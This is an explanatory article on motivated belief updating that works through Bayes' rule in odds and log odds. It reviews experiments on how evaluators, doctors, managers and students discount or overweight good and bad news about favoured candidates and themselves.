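# Motivated belief updating: when and why people discount evidence against a favoured candidate

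## How should a belief change when evidence arrives?

Motivated belief updating is the revision of an opinion in a way that depends on what a person wants to be true. Typically, someone who favours a person, option or hypothesis receives evidence against it and stays more confident than the evidence warrants. For example, a manager who has championed an applicant marks them down slightly after reading a poor reference, but marks another applicant down a lot for an equally poor one. Psychologists, economists and philosophers who study the pattern disagree about how common it is and whether wishes have much to do with it.

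In 1620, Francis Bacon complained that people bend new facts to fit their opinions. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students drew poker chips from bags in front of volunteers and asked them how likely it was that the chips came from one bag rather than another. Economists took up the method around 1980, and around 2010 some of them began to replace the bags with matters that people care about, such as their own intelligence or looks. Barron reviews this later work in *Belief updating* and finds that some experiments show a stronger response to good news (signals that agree with what the participant wishes were true), some show a stronger response to bad news, and some show no difference.

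To call any of this an error, one needs a standard. How far should the poor reference have lowered the manager's opinion?

### Bayes' rule in odds

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is then a single multiplication:

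posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing a signal (one piece of evidence), and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false, so it measures the signal's strength. If several signals are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply.

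The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. How much anyone wants a hypothesis to be true is not part of the formula. But the ratio does depend on background assumptions. A blood test bears on a diagnosis only given some view of how the disease affects blood, so two doctors with different views can get different ratios from the same result without either breaking the rule. This is why experimenters usually tell people exactly how reliable each signal is.

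A manager with no preference for or against an applicant starts with a 60% prior that the applicant is good. The applicant sits tests that come out high or low, and each result is right 75% of the time (the numbers are from a hiring experiment on candidates from favoured groups). A good applicant gets a high score with probability 0.75 and a poor applicant with probability 0.25, so a high score has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a low score has a ratio of 1/3. One high score raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. One low score instead lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

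| Scores so far | Odds | Log odds | Probability | Effect of a 0.1 tilt in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.41 | 60% | 2.4 points |
| One high | 4.5 | 1.50 | 82% | 1.5 points |
| One low | 0.5 | −0.69 | 33% | 2.2 points |
| Two high | 13.5 | 2.60 | 93% | 0.6 points |
| Two low | 0.17 | −1.79 | 14% | 1.2 points |

One high score and one low score cancel, in either order, and leave the manager back at 60%.

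### Why percentage points mislead

The manager's belief rises by 22 points after a high score and falls by 27 after a low one. The rule prescribes this difference, so it is not a bias towards bad news. With a 60% prior, a high score occurs 55% of the time and a low score 45% of the time. The larger fall is less likely, so it balances the smaller rise. The two must balance because nobody should expect, before seeing the score, that a test will on average make them more confident. A manager who moved by 22 points in both directions would give the low score only about four-fifths of its proper weight.

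Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out that taking logs of the odds turns multiplication into addition, which makes the strength of evidence easier to understand. On the log-odds scale, each high score adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and each low score subtracts 1.10, whatever the manager's starting odds.

However, the same shift in log odds can change a percentage by different amounts. A small shift changes a belief p by about p(1 − p) times the shift, and that factor is largest at 50% and approaches zero near 0 and 100%. Suppose a second manager slightly favours the applicant and always ends up 0.1 higher in log odds, whatever the scores. The last column of the table shows the effect in percentage points. This tilt adds about 1.5 times as many points after one low score as after one high score, and about 1.9 times as many after two low scores as after two high ones. The contrast after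 a single score is greater for larger tilts. A tilt of 1 adds about 24 points after a low score and 11 after a high one.

An experimenter who compares the two managers in percentage points will therefore see the tilt toward the favoured candidate appear to grow when the news is bad, though it hasn't. Percentage points can also hide a real difference. If the gap between the managers were 3 points after both a high score and a low one, the underlying tilt would be about 50% larger after the high score. Any claim that people protect a favoured candidate after some evidence histories but not others must still hold once the gaps are converted from percentage points to the underlying tilt.

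Barron avoids the problem by comparing mirror-image situations, which requires no formula for updating. Someone who is 60% sure the applicant is good and sees a low score has the same information, with the labels swapped, as someone who is 40% sure and sees a high score. If people treat the two directions alike, the first person's updated belief that the applicant is good should equal the second person's updated belief that the applicant is poor. (Under Bayes' rule, both are 33%.) People who update too little or too much still pass this test if they do so equally in both directions.

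### Conservatism and the Grether regression

People often change their beliefs too little when evidence arrives. Edwards gave the example of two urns, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue, and a draw of eight red chips and four blue from one of them. Most people put the chance that it was the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. Updating too little on evidence in either direction is called conservatism. A conservative judge stays too confident in a candidate after a low score, as a judge protecting a favourite would, even without favouring that candidate.

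Whether people update too little or too much depends on how strong the signal is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, always starting from even odds. Participants moved too little after signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time, and too much after signals that were right less than 60% of the time. The estimated switching point was 64%. For a signal that is right 75% of the time, the fitted curve implies slight underreaction, with people moving from 50% to about 72% instead of 75%. An experiment testing whether people protect a favoured candidate therefore needs good and bad news of equal strength. If the good news is weak and the bad news is strong, people will overweight the good and underweight the bad because of the difference in strength, even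 if they have no favourite.

The standard tool for measuring all this goes back to the economist David Grether, who in 1980 estimated how much weight people put on the prior and how much on the evidence. Later researchers gave the evidence two weights, one for each direction. In log odds the equation is:

new belief = w₀ × old belief + w₊ × 1.10 (after a high score)

new belief = w₀ × old belief − w₋ × 1.10 (after a low score)

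The 1.10 is the strength of the signals in the example. Volunteers repeatedly state a belief, see a signal and state their belief again, and the researcher finds the weights that best fit their answers. Under Bayes' rule, all three weights equal 1. A weight of 2 on high scores would mean a person reacts to one high score as a Bayesian would to two. If w₀ is below 1, the person underweights the prior, and their belief drifts back towards 50%.

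Möbius and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), use "asymmetry" for overweighting positive feedback relative to negative and "conservatism" for updating too little overall. In the regression, conservatism alone appears as equal weights below 1 on the two kinds of evidence, and asymmetry appears as unequal weights. A person can show both. The table compares four judges who all start at 60% and weigh the prior correctly.

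| Judge | w₊ | w₋ | After one high score | After one low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 82% | 33% |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 46% |
| Discounts contrary evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 46% |
| Inflates supporting evidence | 1.5 | 1 | 89% | 33% |

After a low score, the conservative judge and the judge who discounts contrary evidence both say 46%. No number of low scores would distinguish them without the high score, which only the conservative judge underweights.

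One problem with the regression is that participants report the old belief on the right-hand side themselves, and errors in their reports can distort the estimated weight on the prior. Barron addressed this by assigning participants priors from 1/6 to 5/6, then drawing coloured balls from one of two urns. Because the experimenter had set everything the participants knew, Barron could compute the correct belief at each step and use it to adjust for errors in the reported one. The ordinary estimate had suggested slight neglect of the prior. This apparent neglect disappeared after the adjustment, while the two evidence weights barely changed.

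If all signals are equally strong, weights of 1.2 on favourable signals and 0.8 on unfavourable ones give the same answers as equal weights of 1 plus an upward shift of 0.22 in log odds at every update. A person who becomes a little more hopeful each time somebody asks, regardless of the evidence, will therefore look like an asymmetric updater. Signals of several strengths, or an occasional signal that carries no information, would show the difference, because the shift stays the same size while the effect of a weight scales with the strength of the signal.

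The most serious problem with the regression is its assumption that the latest belief sums up everything a person has seen. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested this by giving participants four signals one at a time and asking for their belief after each. The same participants also did one-shot tasks, in which they received a prior as a number and updated on a single signal. If the assumption holds, a person who has worked up to 80% should respond to the next signal just like a person who has been told 80%. Instead, most participants reacted more to signals that agreed with the earlier ones, and less to signals that conflicted, when they had seen the sequence themselves than when they had been given the prior. The gap reached 15 percentage points, roughly the effect of one more signal. Sarnoff also found that regressions of Grether's type fit poorly beyond the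 first update. Research on protection can therefore measure the response to a signal most cleanly at the first update, because a weight estimated from long sequences mixes how people treat the current signal with how they carry the earlier ones.

### Expecting, wishing and the direction of the error

So far the manager has had an expectation but no wish. Expectations and wishes usually coincide, since people tend to back what they think will win, but an experimenter can set them separately. In Barron's experiment, the stated prior determined what a participant should expect, and the payoffs determined what the participant should hope for. In some groups one urn paid £10 and the other 10 pence, while in a comparison group both paid 10 pence. A participant who starts with a 1/6 chance of the £10 urn expects the 10 pence urn but hopes for the £10 one.

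That participant hopes for the £10 urn but thinks it unlikely, so a ball in its colour is good news that goes against what they expect. Confirmation bias, a tilt towards what one already believes, would lead the participant to give the ball too little weight, while motivated reasoning, a tilt towards what one wants to be true, would lead them to give it too much. If the participant instead started with a 5/6 chance of the £10 urn, the same ball would be both good news and confirming, and both biases would lead them to give it too much weight. Much of the older evidence comes from situations like this, where people hoped for what they expected.

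A signal that was disconfirming can become confirming as the belief changes, and vice versa. Suppose the manager does favour the applicant, and two low scores have reduced the manager's belief from 60% to 14%. A third low score is still bad news, but it now confirms the manager's belief. A high score is still good news, but it is now disconfirming. At 60%, a wishful manager and a merely stubborn one would both have discounted a low score. At 14%, the wishful manager should still discount low scores, while the stubborn one should discount high scores.

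A person whose w₊ is larger than w₋ may be discounting contrary evidence or inflating supporting evidence, and only discounting protects the favourite from contrary evidence. When people are otherwise Bayesian, comparing each weight with 1 shows which they are doing, as in the table of judges. That comparison fails for conservative people, who underweight evidence even when they have no favourite. Suppose a manager gives a favoured applicant's high scores a weight of 0.8 and low scores a weight of 0.5. Both weights are below 1, so the manager appears to discount all the scores, and the low ones most. To tell whether this is so, we need the weight the same manager gives to scores when judging an applicant of no personal interest. If that neutral weight is 0.5 for both high and low scores, the manager is treating the favourite's low scores normally and inflating the high ones. If it is 0.8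 for both, the manager is treating the high scores normally and discounting the low ones.

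## What happened when evaluators judged candidates from favoured groups?

Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, ran a hiring experiment with a neutral comparison. Some participants judged candidates from the group that was doing better, while others judged equally promising candidates when the two groups were level. The manager's 60% prior and the test scores that are right 75% of the time come from this experiment. Here, a favoured candidate is one the judge expects to do well because of figures about the candidate's group. The judges had no obvious reason to want one answer over another.

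### The design

In June 2022 the researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, to serve as candidates. Each took a ten-question maths and science test, and those who scored in the top half counted as above the bar. The candidates also said whether they preferred beaches or mountains, lions or tigers and so on. Their answers formed short profiles that revealed almost nothing about their maths.

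The researchers then put together four pools of 25 men and 25 women.

| Pool | Men above the bar | Women above the bar | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-60 | 60% | 60% | None |
| 60-40 | 60% | 40% | Men |
| 40-60 | 40% | 60% | Women |
| 40-40 | 40% | 40% | None |

In March 2023, 3,200 other Prolific users each evaluated five candidates from one randomly chosen pool, making 16,000 evaluations in all. They saw the rates for men and women in that pool and could look them up again at any time. For each candidate, evaluators read a profile that included the candidate's gender and set a slider to the probability that the candidate was above the bar. They then saw up to five computer-generated signals, each positive or negative and correct 75% of the time. They set the slider again after each signal and finally judged whether the candidate was above or below the bar.

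Half the evaluators had to look at all five signals. The other half could stop at any point and paid 5 cents for each signal they took. One evaluator in ten received a bonus, worth $7 if the verdict on a randomly chosen candidate was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

Coffman and colleagues define relative advantage as the rate in a candidate's own group minus the rate in the other group. In the 60-40 pool, men have a relative advantage of +20 points and women have −20. Everyone in the 60-60 and 40-40 pools has zero.

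Relative advantage should make no difference, so evaluators should, on average, treat a man from the 60-40 pool the same as a man from the 60-60 pool. If 60% of the men are above the bar, a man picked at random has a 60% chance of being above it, however well the women did. The evaluator also compared each candidate with a fixed bar, so candidates were not competing for a limited number of places.

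Before any signal arrived, evaluators rated candidates from a group with a 60% rate about 3 points higher when the other group's rate was 40% than when it was also 60%. They rated candidates from a group with a 40% rate about 3 points lower when the other group's rate was higher. Gender itself had no effect. The average opening estimate was 54% for both men and women, and women gained at least as much as men from belonging to the stronger group. Evaluators had exact figures for their pool, and Coffman and colleagues think this left little room for existing views about women and maths to affect the estimates.

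### Beliefs after the first signals

To study updating, the researchers used only the evaluators who were required to see all five signals, because people who choose to buy a second signal may differ from people who stop after one. They compared evaluators who had given the same opening estimate and seen the same signals, and measured how much relative advantage still affected the new estimate. Any gap is therefore in addition to the 3 points at the start.

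The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a 20-point difference between the groups compared with no difference. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Signals seen | 60% group, other group weaker | 40% group, other group stronger |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | −0.1 (0.5) | −2.2 (0.7) |
| One negative | +1.9 (0.8) | 0.0 (0.7) |
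| Two positive | +0.4 (0.8) | −1.0 (1.3) |
| One of each | +1.5 (0.7) | −0.6 (0.7) |
| Two negative | +3.5 (1.3) | +0.8 (1.0) |

In the 60% groups, evaluators were equally confident in the neutral and favoured candidates after a positive signal. They were about 2 points more confident in the favoured candidate after one negative signal, and about 3.5 points more confident after two. One positive and one negative signal should cancel out, but evaluators who saw both were still 1.5 points more confident in the favoured candidate.

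The 40% groups show the mirror image of this pattern. Candidates from these weaker groups received about 2 points less credit for a positive signal, and group membership made no difference after a negative one. After two signals, none of the estimates for these groups is distinguishable from zero.

So evaluators protected their expectations about a candidate by discounting contrary signals, not by inflating supporting ones. This could work against the candidate. An evaluator who expects a woman from the weaker group to be below the bar gives her too little credit for a good score. Someone who simply liked to see candidates succeed would not do this.

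The protection is small: evaluators spared the favoured candidate about 2 of the 27 points that one negative signal should cost.

### Does the pattern hold up?

Part of the difference between positive and negative signals could arise because percentage points are compressed near 0 and 100%. From a 60% prior, a constant tilt that adds 1.9 points after a negative signal should add about 1.3 after a positive one. But the estimate after a positive signal was −0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

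The estimates can also be converted to log odds if we assume that beliefs matched Bayes' rule. For the 60% groups, the tilt is then 0.08 after one negative signal and −0.01 after one positive signal. For the 40% groups, it is −0.10 after one positive signal and 0.00 after one negative signal. If the estimates are roughly independent, the difference between the two tilts within each type of group is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Combined, the two differences come to about 2.5 standard errors, so the pattern after one signal still holds after the conversion, though not by a wide margin.

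The assumption about where beliefs were on the scale probably exaggerates the compression. For the 60% groups, evaluators' beliefs after all-positive and all-negative histories differed by about 50 points. Under Bayes' rule, the gap would be 48 points after one signal and 79 after two, so evaluators updated less than the rule implies and stayed nearer the middle of the scale, where compression is weaker. The converted tilt for these groups is 0.29 after two negative signals and 0.06 after two positive ones. This difference is large, but only about 1.3 standard errors.

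Evaluators started out more confident in favoured candidates, which could also explain the gaps, because Bayes' rule moves people by different amounts depending on where they start. Coffman and colleagues therefore calculated what Bayes' rule would make of each evaluator's own previous estimate after the signal, and compared evaluators with the same result. The protection after one negative signal was then 2.1 points instead of 1.9, and the credit lost after one positive signal in the weaker group was 2.6 points instead of 2.2. This check rules out biased starting points as the whole explanation, but it doesn't address compression, because the remaining gaps are still measured in percentage points.

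In the same check, the protection after two negative signals fell from 3.5 points to 2.5. The calculation for the second signal starts from the evaluator's estimate after the first, so the second negative signal added those 2.5 points.

Coffman and colleagues call a signal confirming if it agrees with the rate in the candidate's group, however far the evaluator's opinion has since moved. A Bayesian evaluator already doubts the candidate after one negative signal, so someone defending their current opinion would have no reason to discount a second one. Evaluators in the 60-40 and 40-60 pools seem to have discounted the second signal anyway for favoured candidates. They seem to have kept defending the expectation they first formed from the group figures.

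Noise in the sliders is another possible explanation, but the responses to positive signals count against it. If the opening slider recorded evaluators' opinions imperfectly, comparing evaluators with the same opening estimate would leave some of the original 3-point tilt in place, which would look like protection. Some of that remaining tilt should also appear after positive signals, but none did for favoured candidates.

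The researchers also pooled histories of one to five signals and tested whether relative advantage matters less as the share of confirming signals rises. For the 60% groups it clearly does, with the fitted advantage falling from about 3 points when every signal is negative to roughly zero when every signal is positive. For the 40% groups the estimated effect is in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.107). The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, so they do not show that evaluators treat strong and weak groups differently.

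The same interaction was significant for both types of group in the final verdicts. But the verdicts are weaker evidence about histories than they look, because a verdict changes only if the evaluator's belief crosses 50%. Even a constant bias would therefore change verdicts mainly when the evidence is mixed.

In describing their check on starting points, Coffman and colleagues write that relative advantage shapes updating "after confirming signals". This could confuse readers on the paper's central point, because both their estimates and their next paragraph place the effect after disconfirming signals.

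### When evaluators chose how much to learn

Evaluators who could choose how much information to buy bought too little. They bought no signals in a quarter of evaluations, and the median was two. A Bayesian working for the same pay would always buy at least three.

For a candidate from a 60% group, one signal raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 75%. With $6.50 at stake, that increase is worth about 98 cents, and the signal costs 5 cents. After two positive signals, it is still just worth paying for more, because three negatives in a row could reverse the verdict. After three positives, the two remaining signals can't reverse it, so they aren't worth buying.

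When evaluators stopped buying signals, another one had an expected value of more than 50 cents in about half of cases and more than $1 in a third. They weren't saving time either. The researchers attached a small filler task to every skipped signal, and evaluators with a free choice took about three minutes longer than those who had to see every signal. Evaluators may have found it tiring to revise an opinion, or underestimated how much a signal would tell them, but Coffman and colleagues leave the reason open.

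Evaluators who bought no signals were influenced most by the group comparison. A 20-point gap between the groups shifted their opening estimates by about 5.6 points, compared with 2.8 points for evaluators who bought at least one signal. Those who bought none were also about 16 points more likely to pass a favoured candidate than an equally promising candidate when the groups were level. Among evaluators who bought at least one signal, relative advantage had no significant effect on the verdict.

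Evaluators also stopped searching sooner when a signal fitted their expectation. In pools with unequal groups, a confirming first signal made them 5 percentage points less likely to buy a second one, compared with only about 1 point in pools with equal groups. A favoured candidate with one good score was therefore more likely to pass before evaluators saw a bad score that they would have had to discount.

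These choices affected who passed. When evaluators bought their own signals, 67% of candidates from a 60% group passed if the other group was weaker, and 61% passed if the groups were level. Among candidates from a 40% group, 40% passed if the other group was stronger, and 46% passed if the groups were level. Evaluators got about 25% of verdicts wrong, compared with 16% when all five signals were compulsory.

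With compulsory signals, the average effect of relative advantage on the verdict shrank to less than 1 point and was no longer significant. But even after five compulsory signals, evaluators misjudged candidates who didn't fit their group (strong candidates from a 40% group and weak ones from a 60% group) about 3 points more often in the unequal pools than in the level ones. With bought signals, the difference was 7 points.

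### Did the evaluators want anything?

Coffman and colleagues reject motivated reasoning as an explanation for their results, and their design gives them good grounds. Evaluators earned $7 for a correct verdict whether it was "above" or "below", and their verdicts did not affect what the candidates earned. The researchers instead attribute the pattern to a form of stereotyping in which people exaggerate the differences between groups.

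Evaluators may still have had wishes of their own. Some may have wanted their own gender to do well, but that wish would not depend on the other group's pass rate. Some may have defended their opening estimate because they wanted to be right the first time. But evaluators in the level pools also gave an opening estimate, so this would not explain why the pools differ.

The experiment shows that people can protect an expectation when they have no apparent stake in it. It doesn't measure how much hoping for a particular outcome would add to this effect, because the researchers didn't give participants an outcome to hope for.

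### Surgeons, financial advisers and wage offers

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate the correct posterior, so researchers compare how decision-makers respond to similar events involving different people. The most detailed parallel is Sarsons (2017, *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*), which uses 2008 to 2012 records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Sarsons measured a doctor's opinion of a surgeon by the number of patients the doctor referred to that surgeon before and after an operation that went badly or unexpectedly well. Later work gives this measure some support. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026, *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*) found that primary care doctors adjust their referrals to the outcomes of their own patients. Haye (2024, *Effect of patient death on referrals to cardiac specialists*) found that doctors refer fewer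 patients to a heart surgeon after a referred patient dies.

Sarsons matched male and female surgeons who had performed the same kind of operation on similar patients and had been receiving similar numbers of referrals. A bad signal was a death within seven days of the operation, and a good signal was a patient in the riskiest 1% recovering without returning to hospital within 30 days. The study had 7,757 matches for bad signals and 6,979 for good ones.

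Before a patient died, male and female surgeons each received about 0.65 referrals a quarter from the doctor who had referred the patient. After the death, women received 0.22 fewer a quarter and men 0.10 more. Most of these working relationships were new, so referrals would normally have been growing. After a patient's unexpected recovery, men gained about 0.60 referrals a quarter and women 0.35. Sarsons estimates that a man would need three patient deaths before doctors treated him like a woman with one.

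If doctors expect less of female surgeons, they resemble the evaluators in the hiring experiment, discounting a woman's success and forgiving a man's failure. But those evaluators did not punish candidates from the weaker group more for a negative signal, or give candidates from the stronger group extra credit for a positive one. Doctors may have done either or both. Sarsons had no comparison group of surgeons about whom doctors were neutral, so the same figures could mean that doctors reacted too little to deaths among male surgeons' patients or too much to deaths among female surgeons' patients.

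Sarsons tested several explanations other than bias. Unrecorded differences in patient risk could account for the gap only if men's patients were riskier by around 70 percentage points. A death did not predict further deaths better for female surgeons than for male surgeons. The drop in referrals also wasn't limited to the operation that had gone wrong. A Bayesian doctor could have reacted as these doctors did, but only by holding beliefs about male and female surgeons that don't match their measured ability, which was very similar.

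The surgeons' records also show that the gap between men and women was largest when a doctor had just begun to work with a surgeon, and that it narrowed with each successful operation. A woman needed 22 successes with the same doctor in the year before a death for the gap to close. That fits the hiring experiment, where the average bias in verdicts faded once evaluators had to look at five signals.

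However, a bad signal about one person can hurt others in the same group. After a female surgeon's patient died, the share of the referring doctor's new referrals going to other women in the surgeon's specialty fell by 53%, while the death of a male surgeon's patient had no such effect on other men. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, similarly found that managers at a large US retailer who had bad early experiences with Black hires later hired fewer Black workers. A manager who stops hiring from a group also stops receiving signals that could correct their opinion of it, much like an evaluator who buys no signals.

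Among financial advisers, the evidence points more towards liking than expectation. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2022), in *When Harry Fired Sally*, found that after misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. In a working-paper version, they also reported that the women's misconduct was 20% less costly. The gap shrank at firms with more female managers, and ethnic minority men fared better under managers from their own group. Egan and colleagues conclude that managers are more forgiving towards people like themselves. Sarsons, by contrast, found no clear difference between male and female doctors in how they treated female surgeons, although the estimate was noisy. The study of advisers covers only misconduct, so it can't show whether the same managers also gave men more credit for good work.

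Rackstraw (2022), in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market*, used an experiment to look at judges' attitudes directly. In the registered design, people acting as employers saw short anonymous résumés and made wage offers to workers who had taken a maths test. Some employers then saw each group's average score in a small sample of workers, so chance decided whether a group looked better or worse than it really was. The employers then made a second round of offers. They also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to pick up attitudes that people may not report.

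Employers with a stronger implicit bias against Black workers responded more to scores that fitted the bias than to scores that contradicted it. Rackstraw calls this bias-motivated updating, but the correlation with implicit bias doesn't show that motivation was the cause. An employer might quickly associate Black workers with poor performance out of dislike, or because they expect poor performance but would be happy to be proved wrong. Either would make the employer slow to accept a good score.

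## Do people weigh good news about themselves more than bad news?

The evaluators in the hiring experiment had no obvious reason to care which candidates passed. Most people do care whether they are clever or good-looking, so researchers can give participants a preferred conclusion by having them judge themselves. The participant is then the favoured candidate, and good news is a signal that they did well.

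People tend to expect to do well, so a fair test has to compare good and bad news that is equally surprising.

### Looks and intelligence

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked volunteers on intelligence and beauty and asked for their beliefs about their rank. They then truthfully told each volunteer whether he or she ranked above or below another group member chosen at random, and asked again. The comparison left the rank uncertain, because even someone near the top could be compared with someone ranked higher.

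How much such a comparison should change a person's beliefs depends on what they believed before. Losing to a random opponent is a mild surprise for someone who expects to be in the middle and a large one for someone who is sure of being near the top. The volunteers' revisions came fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they were much harder to predict and did not reflect the strength of the news. Volunteers who had received bad news also became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the signal made no difference.

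On this evidence, people respond about correctly to good news but make errors with bad news. These errors aren't always discounting, because someone who changes their belief by the same amount after every piece of bad news will underreact when the news is strong and may overreact when it is weak.

Möbius and colleagues designed a task in which a single probability describes a person's whole belief. In the 2011 working-paper version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, students at a private university took a four-minute online IQ test and then estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four signals, each reading "Top" or "Bottom" and correct 75% of the time, and estimated the probability again after each one. To explain the 75%, the researchers told students that each signal would come from either Wise Bob, a robot that was always right, or Joke Bob, a robot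 that answered at random.

In a Grether-style regression, the students gave good news a weight of 0.37 and bad news a weight of 0.30, where a Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. A student who starts at 50% should go to 75% after "Top" and 25% after "Bottom", but with these weights the student goes to 60% or 42%. The student therefore moves a little under 2 points further after good news than after bad news, a difference about as large as the protection in the hiring experiment. After either signal, the student moves at least 15 points less than a Bayesian would.

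The asymmetry is small, but two further comparisons support it. The 224 students who received two "Top" and two "Bottom" signals had learned nothing overall, but they finished 4.8 points more confident than they began. Möbius and colleagues also compared each "Top" signal with an equally surprising "Bottom" one, as Barron does, and students tended to change their beliefs more after the "Top" signal.

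The gap appeared at the first signal (0.37 against 0.30), when no earlier signals could have influenced the response. It was small and statistically insignificant at the second and third signals and reappeared at the fourth. Students who did well on the IQ test updated as conservatively and as asymmetrically as those who did badly, so the gap is less likely to come from trouble with probabilities.

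### The robot comparison

To test whether people respond this way only to news about themselves or to any signal of success, Möbius and colleagues invited some of the students back a month later to judge a robot instead of themselves. They set the robot's starting chance of being a high performer close to the student's own earlier confidence. If the robot's true type matched the student's, the student saw the same sequence of signals as before.

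| Who the signals were about | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Self, students who made no basic errors | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Robot, the same students | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Self, all returning students with matching signals | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Robot, the same students | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The students in the top two rows updated at least once and never in the wrong direction. They responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves. Relative to news about the robot, they discounted good and bad news about themselves by the same amount (0.36).

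The gap between the weights on good and bad news is 0.10 for both the self and the robot. Möbius and colleagues describe the asymmetry as smaller for the robot because they look at the ratio of the two weights, which falls from 1.29 for the self to 1.15 for the robot. Neither gap is statistically significant, as these estimates come from only 160 observations (20 students with four updates in each task). When the researchers included everyone with matching signals, the gap for the robot was larger than the gap for the self, and it was significant (p = 0.03).

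That comparison supports the claim that people resist information about themselves in general, but gives little support to the claim that they resist bad news in particular. The published 2022 version of *Managing Self-Confidence* concludes from a series of experiments that both biases are substantially weaker when ego is not at stake.

### Quiz scores, dice and the weather

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used a wider set of comparisons and found the opposite asymmetry. He asked 326 students at New York University to judge how likely four events were. One was that they had scored in the top 15% on a maths and English quiz. Another was that they had guessed the average temperature on a random day the previous year to within five degrees Fahrenheit. The other two were unlikely outcomes of virtual dice rolls. For each event, the students received three signals, each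 right two-thirds of the time, and restated their belief after each one.

For a random half of the events, a student stood to win $80 if the event had happened. Coutts also had 30% of students judge someone else's quiz score instead of their own.

| Event | Weight on "yes" signals | Weight on "no" signals |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score in the top 15% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Another student's score in the top 15% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
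| Own temperature guess correct | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Outcome of two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Outcome of four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Students weighed news in nearly the same way whether or not they had a stake in the event. When Coutts compared all the events in which they had a personal or financial stake with all those in which they had none, the weights on good and bad news were 0.59 and 0.78 with a stake, and 0.58 and 0.81 without. In the first two rows, students overweighted bad news relative to good only when the score was their own, which, taken alone, would suggest that people are unduly harsh on themselves. But the gaps were even larger for dice, where pride was not involved.

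Ertac (2011) also found that people weigh bad news about their own performance more than good news. Several other experiments found no difference. Coutts counts Buser and colleagues (2018) and Grossman and Owens (2012) among these. Grossman and Owens asked 78 people about their absolute score rather than their rank. In *Belief updating*, Barron found no asymmetry when only money was at stake.

Coutts suggests that the experiments that find more weight on bad news differ from the others in their mix of signals. When people are asked whether they are in the top half, good and bad signals are about equally common. The events in Coutts's experiment happened only 15% of the time on average, so 63% of the signals were negative. Ertac's participants were also more likely to receive a negative signal than a positive one.

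The mix matters because people's reaction to a signal depended on the signals before it. These are Coutts's estimates for the third signal, arranged by the two that preceded it:

| First two signals | Weight on a third "yes" | Weight on a third "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Two "yes" | 1.21 | 0.56 |
| One of each | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Two "no" | 0.31 | 1.13 |

Students overreacted somewhat to a third signal that agreed with the first two, and gave a contrary one between a third and a half of its proper weight. Sarnoff found the same tendency in sequences with no personal stake. In an experiment where most signals are bad, the first two signals will usually be bad when they agree, so the average student will seem to overweight bad news. Order also mattered. After a "no" followed by a "yes", students gave a "no" as the third signal more weight than a "yes" (1.11 against 0.79). After a "yes" followed by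 a "no", they treated the two alike.

Coutts looked for this explanation after seeing his results, and the figure for a third "yes" in a row is based on only 68 observations. Students who receive two bad signals may also differ from students who receive two good ones. Still, the account explains why the asymmetry could reverse between laboratories. It does not explain the gap that Möbius and colleagues found at the first signal, when there were no earlier signals to agree with.

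Möbius and colleagues found that women updated less than men, though not significantly more asymmetrically, and suggested that more women than men might value a flattering belief for its own sake. Coutts's experiment weakens this explanation, because women also updated less than men there, and the difference was as large for neutral events as for events in which participants had a stake.

### Whether the truth will come out

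Coutts had told his students that they would learn the truth at the end of the session. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, suspected that this mattered, because people get little enjoyment from an inflated opinion of themselves if they know it will soon be corrected.

To test the idea, Drobner recruited 200 people in Munich to solve 15 puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests, and put them in groups of four. Each person estimated their chances of holding each rank within their group. Drobner then told half of them that they would learn their true rank at the end, and the other half that they never would. Next, each person learned whether they had beaten one randomly picked member of their group, and estimated the chances again.

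Drobner compared how far people's expected rank moved with how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule. The slope of that relationship is 1 for a Bayesian.

| Group | Slope after good news | Slope after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Would never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Would learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 |

People who expected to learn the truth treated good and bad news much alike, while those who expected never to learn it followed Bayes' rule far more closely after good news than after bad news. If expecting never to learn the truth had simply made people hopeful, it should have changed their responses to good news too, but the two groups' responses to good news did not differ significantly.

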